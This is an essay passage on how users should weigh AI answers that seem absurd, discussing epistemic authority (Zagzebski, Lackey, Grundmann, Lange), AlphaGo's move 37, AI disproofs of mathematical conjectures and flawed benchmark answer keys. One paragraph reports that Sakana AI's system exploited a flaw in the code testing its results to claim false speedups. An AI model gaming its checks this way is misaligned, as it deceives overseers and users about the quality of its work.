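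Nurses on a ward for newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. When researchers questioned them about particular cases, they identified cues that weren't yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse from an adult ward might have found a correct warning absurd because of her experience.

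Stock traders fail the first condition. If they could predict a share's performance from public information, its price would already reflect that information. Long-term political forecasters also fail the first condition, since the experts Philip Tetlock studied for years did no better than people who read newspapers.

Sometimes the feedback itself misleads. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had a knack for picking out patients who were about to get typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he gave them the disease he had predicted.

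The diner has had ideal training for sensing that a share can't be larger than the bill, because totals and shares follow the same rule everywhere and she has paid bills all her life. Probability puzzles give much worse feedback. In the three-door game, a single result doesn't tell you whether you chose well, because someone who sticks with the first door still wins a third of the time. Regular feedback over many games can teach the better choice even without any understanding. In a 2010 experiment by Herbranson and Schroeder, pigeons that played the game repeatedly learned to switch almost every time.

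A user can't tell from her impressions alone which of them come from real skill. Kahneman and Klein say that correct intuitions feel no different from those produced by a crude rule of thumb, and that confidence often comes from how well the information fits together, whatever its quality. Their example is a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, where the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone immediately thinks that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. Checking takes a few seconds, yet about half the students at universities such as MIT and Princeton gave the wrong answer, as did up to 90% at somewhat less selective ones.

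Expertise helps less than one might hope, because people tend to be expert in only parts of their profession. Auditors may be excellent with accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein reproduce a list of professions with real expertise that includes mathematicians, yet hundreds of people with PhDs were wrong about the three doors. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard professor who specialized in probability, told Tierney that his first reaction to similar problems had been wrong "time after time", so he had presumably learned when to ignore it.

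People who know least about a subject may be the worst at judging whether an answer is absurd. Grundmann draws on work by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who found that people who did badly on a test tended to overrate how well they had done. He explains that they judge their competence by cues such as how easily reasons come to mind, which are unreliable in people who lack the skill. Such people will be confident and find most opposing views outrageous. Critics have argued that part of Kruger and Dunning's result is a statistical artifact, since people with very low scores can hardly underrate themselves. But the narrower point, that the ease of finding reasons is a poor guide for a beginner, doesn't depend on the size of the effect.

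Grundmann argues that the feeling of outrageousness may work well enough in ordinary life but becomes a bias when people listen to experts. Expert judgments are often new, so they conflict with what the listener already believes, and often unintuitive, which makes them harder to take in. He gives the example of the television host Rosie O'Donnell, who said that the World Trade Center towers fell in nine seconds, as fast as an object dropped from the top, and that this was physically impossible. The collapse took 14 to 16 seconds, and experts' simulations found that such a time was to be expected. Few people have any experience that could teach them how long a skyscraper takes to fall. Kahneman and Klein use a fire in a skyscraper with damaged heat shielding as an example of one that even experienced firefighters have had no chance to learn about.

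### The case for the absurdity heuristic

People still have to decide quickly which strange claims deserve attention. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, discusses the rule of thumb they use, which is that the less something resembles what normally happens, the less likely it is. Yudkowsky accepts that the rule usually works. For example, nearly all objects fall when you let go of them. But a helium balloon doesn't, and he describes three circumstances in which relying on the rule becomes a bias.

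The first is when you know the underlying laws and can calculate the answer, as with the balloon or the rope. The second is when you have abstract information that ought to outweigh the surface impression. An AI's record would be information of this kind, though a percentage is easy to forget when the answer looks ridiculous. The third is when surface appearances aren't stable, which he thinks is true of the future. In 1913 prosecutors accused the inventor Lee de Forest of fraud for claiming that people would soon be able to send the human voice across the Atlantic. They called the claim absurd, but engineers did it two years later.

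Yudkowsky claims that over the last few centuries people would have predicted the future better by saying "I don't know" than by rejecting what seemed absurd. Commenters objected that his sample was biased, since people remember the absurd predictions that came true. One recalled a list of predictions from 1900, perhaps half of which were right or close.

Another commenter's example helps show how much harm the rule does. Suppose that calling a claim absurd means giving it a 1% chance, and that one in ten of the claims you call absurd is true. If you judge ten of them, nine false and one true, and score yourself by multiplying together the probabilities you gave to what actually happened, you get 0.99 nine times over, multiplied by 0.01, which is about 0.009. Someone who gave every claim a 10% chance would score about 0.039, four times as much. Someone who said "I don't know" and gave each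 one 50% would score only 0.001. So calling the claims absurd is a mistake here, but it still scores about nine times higher than having no opinion. The harm comes from extreme confidence, since if "absurd" meant one chance in 10,000, the score would be about 0.0001, a tenth of the score for having no opinion.

Scott Alexander goes further in defending the rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* (2022). He had mocked Neom, a Saudi project that included a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, and a reader asked whether calling it absurd was enough. Alexander replied that every argument eventually rests on such judgments. He could calculate that the building would cost ten times its budget, but that assumes the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could study Saudi construction costs, but that assumes they aren't hiding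 a miraculous technology. Nobody can finish questioning every assumption, but people who never question any will reject evolution because it seems obvious to them that monkeys can't turn into humans.

Alexander admits that his advice on where to stop is mediocre. He suggests recording predictions to find out how often "absurd" things happen, and occasionally investigating something you are sure of. He also recommends asking why a claim came to your attention. If you wonder for no reason whether a random number will be 282,058, you can forget about it. The claim that Neom is possible deserves more thought because a government is spending money on the project, and to dismiss the claim you have to explain why it would do that if the idea were hopeless. His explanation is that the king is a megalomaniac and that people are afraid to tell him.

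People usually defend the absurdity heuristic by saying that almost every strange claim one could make is false, and that nobody has time to check them all. If five odd answers a day each took twenty minutes to check, a user would lose more than an hour and a half. This is a strong reason not to investigate everything, but it applies less well to AI answers because, as with Price's newspaper, most of the strange claims that a reliable source actually makes may be true. A user who dismisses one should give the kind of explanation that Alexander gives for the Saudi government, such as a misread receipt or a known weakness of the system.

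### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, though professionals would normally have played closer to the side. One commentator on the English-language broadcast called it a very strange move, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. Lee took about 15 minutes to reply. He lost the game, and professionals came to admire the move. According to DeepMind, the program estimated the chance that a human would play there at about one in 10,000.

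Go professionals could still meet something genuinely new, even though the game has fixed rules and clear results. In that respect Go seems similar to chess, which Kahneman and Klein name as one of the few activities where a master won't meet anything new. But Go professionals had learned from games between people, so none of them had seen what happens after a move that people don't play. Their intuition was excellent within that experience, while AlphaGo had also played huge numbers of games against itself and was no longer confined to it.

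Winning a game doesn't prove that each move in it was good, and the commentators could still recognize some of a stronger player's mistakes. In the fourth game, after Lee found a brilliant move of his own, AlphaGo played a series of moves that looked like blunders to the people watching. They were blunders, and Lee won. The same sort of reaction to AlphaGo had been wrong three days before. The blunders in the KataGo games described earlier were also real.

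### AI against the mathematicians

In mathematics, people can often settle whether a surprising answer is right. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had refuted Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Erdős thought that even in the best arrangement, the number of such pairs would grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Refuting the conjecture requires arrangements of ever more points in which the number of pairs keeps growing faster than that.

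Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* reports that mathematicians had believed the conjecture was true. The prompt allowed the model to either prove or disprove the conjecture, and the model tried to disprove it. Its counterexample used algebra and number theory, which seemed to have little to do with the problem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who campaigns for computer-checked proofs, writes in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that he first asked whether the argument was available in Lean, a programming language in which software verifies every step of a proof. At that point it wasn't, so acceptance depended on mathematicians reading the argument.

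The Jacobian conjecture, an even older problem dating from 1939, was disproved two months later. It concerns functions built from polynomials that turn one list of numbers into another. Such a function's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, another polynomial function can always reverse the first one. On July 19, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample and announced it on social media. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have since verified it. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it had been verified by the time Buzzard woke up in London the next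 morning.

They could do it so quickly because a counterexample of this kind is much easier to check than to find. Anyone with the formulas can work out the determinant and see whether it is constant. If two different inputs also give the same output, the function has no inverse and the conjecture is false. A checker doesn't have to trust the AI, the company or the reasoning that led to the formulas.

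Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia, wasn't impressed. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, he thinks that machines are naturally good at searching through huge numbers of polynomials, and that a counterexample settles a question without teaching anyone much. He contrasted it with the result in May, which mathematicians could unpack and build on. Similarly, Vazsonyi's simulation showed Erdős that he was wrong, but it took Graham's explanation to show him why.

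People have also overturned strong mathematical intuitions without AI. The bunkbed conjecture concerns two identical networks, one above the other, joined by vertical posts, with some connections removed at random. Mathematicians felt sure that, starting on the lower level, it must be easier to reach a point on that level than its counterpart above (Quanta Magazine, 2024). Three mathematicians refuted this in 2024 with a network of 7,222 points in which the upper point is very slightly easier to reach. Nobody can picture a network that large, and small ones had given no reason to doubt the conjecture.

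An AI result that surprises specialists can still be wrong. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its system had rewritten standard code for graphics chips so that some of it ran up to 100 times faster. Specialists had worked on such code for years, so the claim was hard to believe. Outside programmers soon tried the new code, and one found that it ran about three times slower than the standard code. The company then admitted that its system had exploited a flaw in the code that tested its results. That October, an OpenAI executive wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions.

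In the October case, the model's answers were useful but the executive's description of them was false. Anyone who remembered this in May 2026 had good reason to be suspicious of another OpenAI announcement about an Erdős problem. That suspicion was a reason to wait for mathematicians to check the argument, and people who waited would have reached the right conclusion both times.

When a layperson read that the Jacobian conjecture was false, this probably didn't seem wrong to her, because she didn't know what the conjecture was. Only specialists knew enough to be surprised, and their surprise may have been milder than that of vos Savant's readers, since they knew that nobody had proved the conjecture. A person can believe for years that something is probably true without having a strong impression that its denial is false.

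### When the answer key is wrong

Tests of AI systems provide many more cases in which an AI and an expert disagree, because each question comes with an approved answer. In 2026 two organizations examined how good those answers were.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. A model writes a fix, and automatic tests decide whether it works. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the tasks and that at least 59.4% of those had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It had chosen the 138 because models often failed them. Flawed tests cause failures, so they will be more common in this sample than in the whole set. If the other 362 tasks had no flawed tests, about 82 tasks would be affected, or 16% of the set.

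In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult math problems with definite answers. Epoch found errors in 42% of all the problems. OpenAI's 59.4% covered only problems that models had failed, so Epoch's figure is better evidence of how common errors are in a whole benchmark. But an error in a problem doesn't always make its official answer wrong.

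Faulty answer keys do the most harm when a model is very good. Suppose 20% of a key's answers are wrong and an AI gets 70% of the questions right, with the two kinds of mistake unrelated. Out of 100 questions, the AI is right and the key wrong on 14, the key is right and the AI wrong on 24, and both are wrong on 6, where we can assume they give different answers. So the AI is right in 14 of 44 disagreements, or about a third. If the AI improves to 95%, it is right in 19 of 24, or about four fifths. For much the same reason, an answer that seems absurd is more likely to be right when it comes from a very reliable AI.

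But neither audit measures the false-alarm rate, because an answer can fail to match the key without seeming absurd to anyone. In some of the tasks OpenAI examined, the tests required a detail that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name. A programmer would have seen nothing odd in a fix rejected for lacking that detail. A correct answer can also seem absurd to someone who has no key.

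### Where right answers seem absurd

No source discussed here has measured false-alarm rates separately for different kinds of question, so the order in the table below is a judgment based on these cases. The table runs from the lowest rate to the highest, for a user with no special training unless otherwise noted.

| Kind of question | How often a right answer is likely to seem absurd | Reason |
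|---|---|---|
| Shares, totals and other sums with an obvious limit | Very rarely | She has a lifetime of practice, and the likeliest cause is that she misread the figures |
| Everyday errands, such as taking a car to be washed | Very rarely | She finds out at once when she gets it wrong |
| Routine cases in her own job | Rarely, if the job gives prompt feedback | She has learned the cues, though not for cases she has never met |
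| Recent news | Sometimes | Real events can be improbable, and she may not have heard about them |
| Questions with an unstated rule | Sometimes | The answer may be right for the rule the AI assumed, as with software versions or the game show host |
| Sizes and distances far outside daily life | Often | She may judge a proportion when the question asks for an amount, as with the rope |
| Chances that depend on new information | Often | Single results teach her little, as with the three doors |
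| Science that conflicts with everyday experience, such as relativity | Often | Her experience comes from conditions in which the difference doesn't show |
| Play and research beyond what experts have seen, judged by an expert | Often | Her training covers what people have already tried, as with move 37 |

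## Which reasons a user may still hold against a more reliable judge

A user who knows that her instincts about probability are poor might decide to ignore them and believe whatever a better judge tells her. Some philosophers think people should treat every recognized authority this way on any question in the authority's field. On this view, called preemption, the authority's judgment replaces a person's own reasons on the matter. Linda Zagzebski gave its best-known defense in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, which borrows from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority.

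Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, retells Zagzebski's example of a red traffic light. If you accept the authority of the law, you stop because the law requires it. You may still be in a hurry or worried about a fine, but you don't weigh these reasons in deciding to stop. Zagzebski thinks an authority's word should affect your beliefs in the same way.

A review of Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes another feature of authority, content-independence, which means that you would have had the same reason to believe the authority if it had given a different answer. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense. An AI that divides bills better than you do would presumably qualify too, so you would have the same reason to believe its answer of $450 as you would have had if it had answered $43.

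### Why adding your own opinion can make things worse

Raz supports preemption with what Lackey calls the Track Record Argument. Suppose you would get 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions right on your own, an AI gets 95% right, and your mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. Out of 1,000 questions, you can expect to disagree on 320, and the AI will be right on 285 of these. If you always accept its answer, you make 50 mistakes. If you give its opinion extra weight but still stick to your own in a fifth of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, you correct 7 of its mistakes and add 57 of your own, for a total of 100. Raz concludes that you can reach the authority's level only by letting its judgment replace yours every time.

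Zagzebski also compares people with rats at predicting the next flash of a light. The light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats always choose the more common color, so they are right 75% of the time. People choose green only about three times in four, which makes them right about 62.5% of the time if the flashes follow no pattern.

Grundmann prefers an argument about evidence. Sara, a pupil, learns of Einstein's discovery that two events needn't be either simultaneous or not. This contradicts everything in her experience. But Einstein had the same everyday experience and presumably took it into account when he reached his view. If Sara weighs her experience against his verdict, she counts it twice. Suppose that an expert who has considered all the evidence is 95% confident, but Sara settles on 85% because the idea feels so strange. She has moved away from a judgment she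 considers better than her own, so the change is most likely a mistake.

Grundmann sees nothing mysterious in one reason making others unusable. If some widgets look red to you, you have a reason to believe they are red. When a trustworthy colleague tells you that they are under red lamps, your visual impression no longer supports that belief. Einstein's verdict undermines Sara's experience of simultaneity as evidence in the same way. But the argument fails if Sara has reason to think that she has evidence Einstein lacked, that he was relying on something outside physics, or that the same evidence allows more than one reasonable answer.

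### Lackey's objection

In Lackey's example, you regard your pastor as an authority on morality, and he makes the outrageous claim that women are morally inferior to men. You have a great deal of evidence that he is wrong, but under preemption you may not use it, so it would be rational for you to believe him. Lackey considers this a strong reason to reject preemption.

Zagzebski anticipated the problem with her example of a physician who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. She answers that you can stop regarding someone as an authority because they make an outrageous claim. You trust your belief that you shouldn't take so many pills more than you trust your judgment that this physician is a good guide to your health.

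Lackey replies that many people won't stop. In a community where everyone has learned that women are inferior, the pastor's claim causes no alarm, and on Zagzebski's account its members believe it rationally. Where the claim does cause alarm, the listener must have compared it with what she already believed, which looks like the weighing preemption was meant to rule out. Making that comparison also fits poorly with the Track Record Argument, which supports always following the authority.

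Lackey thinks that argument proves less than its defenders claim. Someone who kept all her own reasons but always gave the authority's word more weight would do as well as the rats. Lackey says this person could do even better by following the authority except when she is certain that it is wrong or when what it says is highly doubtful.

Whether you would do better by overruling the AI only when you feel certain depends on how often you are right in those cases. Suppose you feel certain in 10 of the 320 disagreements. If you are right in 9, your mistakes fall from 50 to 42. If you are right in only 4, they rise to 52. Lackey also mentions an exception for cases where you *know* that the authority is wrong. That exception would never lead you wrong, because nobody can know something false. But you can only go by what you think you know, and you can be mistaken about that. Many readers who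 wrote to Marilyn vos Savant about the three doors were certain that her answer was wrong, but it was right.

Lackey proposes instead that we treat experts as advisors, as a jury does when it hears experts from both sides and weighs what they say together with everything else. On this total evidence view of authority, the mass of evidence against an expert's outrageous claim outweighs the claim. The view is attractive for AI users because they may go on thinking for themselves, but Lackey's own example shows a drawback. If you are bad at recognizing sexism and your colleague is excellent at it, weighing her judgment against yours brings back the beliefs that make you bad at it.

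She also expects advisors to give reasons, and thinks you can judge them partly by how clearly they explain things and how well they answer questions. That is a reasonable way to judge a hospital ethicist but a risky way to judge a chatbot, because chatbots' explanations were little help in spotting wrong answers in Akimitsu's experiment.

*Expertise and Authority* (2019), a reply to Lackey, proposes that we treat experts sometimes as authorities and sometimes as advisors, depending on the epistemic and moral concerns involved.

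### Grundmann's outside reasons

Grundmann agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski's reply doesn't work. If your colleague says that the widgets are under red lamps, you can't refute her by looking again and seeing that they look very red. Likewise, reasons that carry no weight can't undermine an expert's authority, however many you have. So Grundmann denies that you may reject an expert's verdict simply because it is outrageous.

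He thinks you can still reject many such verdicts, because an expert preempts only the reasons that belong to her own domain. You may use what you know about the opinions of other experts, along with logic, the meanings of words, and other sciences. His example is the forecaster who predicts a rain of potatoes. Rain is by definition liquid, so the prediction may contradict itself. If she means only that potatoes will fall from the clouds, you can still doubt her using some physics and no meteorology. A tornado can lift objects and drop them again, but potatoes grow underground, and a wind that picked up nothing else would be extraordinary.

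Grundmann gives several reasons why you need not believe a calculator that displays 2 + 2 = 5. Perhaps nobody can grasp the numbers without believing that 2 + 2 = 4, in which case no testimony could overturn the belief, though he admits that philosophers dispute this. You also know from school and textbooks that mathematicians say 4. Finally, a calculator may be better than you at hard sums but not at this one. If so, it has no authority over you here, and you may rely on your own arithmetic.

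In the restaurant, a diner may not use her own mental arithmetic to reject the figure of a friend who is better at such sums. But a part can't be larger than the whole, and Paul, the friend who says €450, almost certainly believes this too. His figure contradicts that belief, so she can reject it on logical grounds. If Paul gave up his belief to save his figure, she could point out that mathematicians accept the rule.

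Counting this way, Grundmann finds that his diner or patient can reject the outrageous verdict in six of his eight cases. The other two are the physician and the pastor. In ordinary life you can reject what they say as well, because you would have heard of people taking thousands of pills an hour if doctors prescribed them, and you know that other moral thinkers disagree with the pastor. But Grundmann accepts that if you lived in a community with no outside information, it would be rational to believe both, although both are probably wrong. He finds this acceptable because rational people are sometimes mistaken, and a rule of rejecting everything outrageous would have led Sara to reject relativity.

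The isolated patient may have a better defense than Grundmann allows. Four thousand pills an hour is more than one a second, day and night, and even if each pill took up only a tenth of a milliliter, the patient would have to swallow almost ten liters of them a day. Grundmann suggests that 40,000 pills an hour might be physically impossible but 4,000 might not, though 4,000 seems doubtful too. The problem he raises returns with a prescription of forty pills a day. An isolated patient might find that outrageous, but she would have no reason from outside medicine to reject it. She would also be wrong to dismiss it for seeming outrageous, because some people with cystic fibrosis take about that many.

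Grundmann's comparison with the lamps has a weak point. In a footnote he considers whether an outrageous verdict might be a sign that the expert has made a slip, is joking, or has taken a bribe. He rejects this because the widgets' red appearance is no sign that the colleague is lying about the lamps. He is right about the lamps, since red lamps make widgets of every color look red. But experts' wrong answers may seem outrageous to a listener much more often than their right ones do. If she has kept a record and found that 30 of the 40 answers that seemed absurd to her were wrong, she has evidence about her own reactions rather than about medicine or arithmetic, and Grundmann's rule ought to let her use it. Someone who has never tested her reactions doesn't have this reason.

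He also concedes that the full argument applies only when you have strong grounds for regarding someone as an expert. When you have only second- or third-hand evidence of expertise, he leaves open that you might reject a verdict simply because it is outrageous. Most people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a lease have only this weaker kind of evidence. They know that the system is impressive in general but have no accuracy figures for questions like theirs.

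### Whether an AI can be an authority

Lange considers preemption for AI systems specifically. He sees its appeal, since some specialized systems never tire and give more consistent results than people. But he thinks the usual objections to preemption are stronger for AI. A user who knows how often a system is right may assume that its output already reflects her reasons when it doesn't. And a doctor who replaces her own grounds for a diagnosis with a bare output loses those grounds without getting any new ones from the system.

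He proposes a total evidence view, on which the AI's output contributes to the user's reasons instead of replacing them. She should withhold or reconsider her deference under any of four conditions:

- the question lies outside the system's validated domain;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

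Otherwise she defers.

Absurdity isn't on Lange's list, so a user who receives the $450 answer needs one of the listed conditions to justify not deferring to it. She might know that the system often misreads photographs of receipts, get a different figure when she does the division on a calculator, or remember that the waiter had already corrected the bill. Much of the list overlaps with Grundmann's, which also gives weight to other experts, evidence the authority lacks, and the limits of a domain. Since Lange's user defers whenever none of the conditions holds, she will often do what Grundmann recommends. The two views differ when she has only reasons that the AI has already considered. Grundmann gives those reasons no weight, while Lange says that the AI's output should be integrated with them, though his rule doesn't specify how much they weigh.

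Lange adds that few current systems meet the standard for deference. The closest are narrow ones, such as medical imaging tools that have gone through rigorous clinical validation. A general chatbot has been validated in hardly any domain, so on his view its users may often be entitled to withhold deference even before reading its answer.

Lange draws on Rico Hauswald's functional view, in which authority depends on whether a source is better placed to provide reliable knowledge. On such a view, a system without beliefs or intentions could still be an authority. Some philosophers doubt that an AI can be an authority at all. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, replies to Hauswald that something that can't take responsibility or be held accountable can't be an epistemic authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine epistemic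 expertise, however accurate their predictions are.

These objections may be good reasons not to put an AI in charge of a hospital ward, but they do little to settle what a user should believe about a disputed answer. Nobody can hold a thermometer accountable, but you would still be foolish to trust your own guess about a child's temperature over its reading. Raz's calculation depends only on how often each party is right, here 95% and 70% of the time, so the result is the same whether or not the more reliable party deserves to be called an authority.

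### When a doctor and an AI disagree

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) group practical proposals for such disputes in medicine into three approaches and criticize each. One approach is for the doctor to defer to the AI. Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor is epistemically obliged to align her verdict with a superior AI's, though they worry about the effect on patient-centered care. Grote and Berens find deference reasonable when the doctor and the system are about equally confident, because the developers have probably trained the system on the opinions of several experts.

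Official guidance leans toward letting doctors overrule AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and the World Health Organization wants clinicians to be able to override AI decisions. Pozzi and colleagues object that such rules leave doctors to work out when overruling is appropriate. They cite the 2015 Smiler rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers in Britain, where somebody overruled a computerized safety system and five people were seriously injured. The power to overrule an AI also has no bearing on whether the AI is right, so a doctor who makes the final decision about a scan may still have to give the AI's reading a great deal of weight.

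Kempt and Nagel make the remaining proposal, that a doctor should consult a second doctor whenever an AI contradicts her diagnosis. Suppose that the question is yes-or-no, both answers are equally common, the AI is right 95% of the time, each doctor is right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When the first doctor and the AI disagree, the AI is right about 77% of the time. If the second doctor sides with the AI, this rises to 95%. If she sides with her colleague, it falls to about 37%, so the doctors are more likely to be right. An AI that is right 99% of the time, though, would be right about three times in four even against both doctors. Doctors with the same training also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

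Pozzi and colleagues also object that some decisions can't wait for another doctor, who may suggest yet another treatment. The rule also treats agreement as safe, although the doctor and the AI may both be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues would rather ask what the disagreement is about. In their invented case, an AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung. The doctor prefers to withhold the drug and watch closely, because the patient has a history of bleeding, seems stable and is afraid of the drug. She may have evidence that the AI lacks, or the two recommendations may give different weight to the same risks. The AI's output might lead her to settle on a third option, a short course of treatment.

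A compromise makes sense for a dose, where several choices can be reasonable, but not for whether the patient has a clot. The paper's recommendation to live with some disagreements is therefore more persuasive about what to do than about what to believe when a question has a definite answer.

### When the AI is better at logic and physics too

Grundmann's reply depends on experts being specialists. A meteorologist knows more than you about weather, but you can fall back on physics. In another footnote, he considers the objection that a first-rate meteorologist probably knows more physics than you too, and answers that you can still rely on what physicists say. With a general-purpose AI, this exception is the normal case, since the system that forecasts the potatoes may also be more reliable than you on physics, logic and the meanings of words.

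The table applies his grounds to such an AI.

| Outrageous verdict | Ground for rejecting it | If the AI also beats the user at logic and science |
|---|---|---|
| Take 4,000 pills an hour | Other doctors don't prescribe this | Survives, if she learns it from somewhere other than the AI |
| 2 + 2 = 5 | Mathematicians say 4, and she is as good as anyone at this sum | Both survive |
| It will rain potatoes | The meaning of "rain", and physics | Her own physics is preempted, but not what physicists say |
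| Women are morally inferior to men | Other moral thinkers disagree | Survives, but it is hard to show which moral thinkers are reliable |
| Knowledge has turned out false | Knowledge has to be true | Survives if the point is easy enough for her to be as reliable as the AI |
| There are no numbers, or no moral truths | Most philosophers disagree | Survives, though philosophers' majorities are no proof |
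| Each share is €450 | A part can't be larger than the whole | Survives, because the step is so easy |
| A theory that contains an obvious contradiction | Logic | Survives only for contradictions as plain as this |

The user's case against the AI now depends largely on what other people think, and this evidence has two weaknesses. If she asks the AI itself what most doctors prescribe, she has no outside evidence, and she may not have much if she reads a web page that an AI wrote. Majority opinion is also least helpful when an AI has found something new. Mathematicians' belief in Erdős's unit-distance conjecture was weak evidence against the AI's counterexample because they had formed it before they saw the counterexample. A user should ask what experts think once they have examined the answer.

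Grundmann says that even the agreement of laypeople can outweigh an expert. He imagines an expert who is right 90% of the time and 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time and unanimously disagree with her. If each layperson is right 51% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and they judge independently, 55 are enough to outweigh her. But the laypeople have to be right more often than not. On the three-door problem they usually weren't, so a crowd of letter writers who all said "one half" provided no evidence against vos Savant.

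A user may also rely on her own judgment of easy steps, for a different reason. By Grundmann's definition, an expert has to be more reliable than the user at judging this sort of thing in this sort of way. An AI may be far better than the diner at adding up forty items and dividing by five, but it can hardly be better at seeing that 450 is more than 215. Even if a tiny advantage were enough for the AI to preempt her judgment here too, she could ask it, in a new conversation, whether one of five equal shares can be larger than the total. If it answers no, she can set its authority on the easy question against its authority on the hard one, as Grundmann sets Paul's belief about parts and wholes against his €450.

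The most common reason may be that the user has evidence the AI doesn't have. The AI has only the photograph and whatever she typed. If two friends left early and paid, or the waiter has just replaced the bill, she knows something that would have changed a competent judge's answer. She can also know things about her own body that the AI can't observe. Grundmann holds that if you feel terrible pain and a physician tells you from a brain scan that you are not in pain, you may reject this, because you have a way of knowing that the physician lacks. An AI that reads the scan better than any physician would lack it too.

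There are also verdicts that nobody can accept on authority. If an AI tells you that no AI can be trusted about anything, taking its word for this would remove your reason to believe it. Grundmann makes this point about an expert who claims that there are no experts. A narrower warning doesn't create this paradox. If a chatbot tells you that it often misreads handwritten receipts, you can believe it and check the bill.

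### Moral verdicts that no test can settle

The discussion so far has assumed that somebody can eventually find out who was right. Questions in ethics and philosophy may also have right answers, but we can't check them with a till receipt or a simulation. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who points out that we recognize experts most easily when there is an independent check on who gets things right, and that we have no such check for morality. In *Are There Moral Experts?*, an episode of the podcast biounethical, the hosts describe her as holding that moral expertise is in principle no more problematic than other kinds, but that moral experts are especially hard to identify.

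Zagzebski also defends authority in morality and religion. But Raz's argument begins with cases in which you know you are wrong more often than the authority, and nobody can count moral mistakes the way one counts mistakes in splitting a bill. On such questions, the AI's reliability, r, is unknown, and so are the rates at which its right and wrong answers seem absurd to the user. Its excellent record in mathematics is poor evidence that it is right about whether lying is ever permissible. The difficulty of checking moral answers also makes the isolated pastor less troubling for Grundmann. His argument applies only to someone the congregation has reason to regard as a moral expert, and it is unclear what that reason could be, though its members may have weaker grounds, such as the pastor's learning or his good judgment about their quarrels.

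An AI can still be demonstrably good at part of the work. Lackey borrows Alvin Goldman's distinction between a field's primary questions, such as whether abortion is wrong, and secondary questions about the existing arguments and what people have said about them. A user can check whether an AI has described an argument correctly, whether the conclusion follows, and whether the factual claims are true. If the AI passes these checks, she has good reason to believe that the premises lead to the conclusion, but no reason yet to believe the premises.

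So she may be unable to find a flaw in the argument and still be unable to believe its conclusion. G. E. Moore, an English philosopher, faced a similar problem in lectures he gave in 1910–11. David Hume's principles seemed to imply that nobody can know that a material object exists. Moore replied that he was more certain that he knew a particular pencil existed than he was of Hume's principles. He concluded that at least one of the principles was false, without first having to show which. Philosophers now call this a Moorean reply. Zagzebski's answer about the 4,000 pills is similar, because the patient compares two beliefs and keeps the one she trusts more.

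Suppose an AI concludes that a surgeon ought to kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. It argues that the right act is always the one with the best outcome, that five deaths are worse than one, and that the killing would have no further consequences. The user is 99% sure that the conclusion is false. She had thought each premise about 90% likely, but she can't consistently hold all these opinions. If the premises together imply the conclusion, her doubts about them must add up to at least 99%, so she must think at least one premise has a 33% or greater chance of being false. Here she can easily pick the first, because hardly anyone is as sure that only outcomes matter as that the surgeon may not kill his patient.

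Moore's reply works better against an argument than against a judge with a proven record. When a mathematician tells Sara's class something strange, the class has evidence that a good proof exists, even if nobody can show it to them. An AI's bare moral verdict provides little evidence of that kind, so the user loses less by relying on her own conviction. But if the AI's reasons included a fact she could check, such as how often a drug kills people, her certainty about the moral conclusion would not justify rejecting that fact.

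Moore's reply also protects false convictions as readily as true ones. In 1792, Thomas Taylor parodied Mary Wollstonecraft's *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*. The parody suggested that if her arguments for women were sound, similar ones would show that animals had rights, which Taylor expected readers to find absurd. A reader of the time could have been more certain that women were not men's equals than of any of Wollstonecraft's premises. The pastor's isolated congregation could use Moore's reply against a visitor who told them that he was wrong. Einstein's contemporaries could have used it to reject his account of simultaneity, although physicists eventually answered them with experiments.

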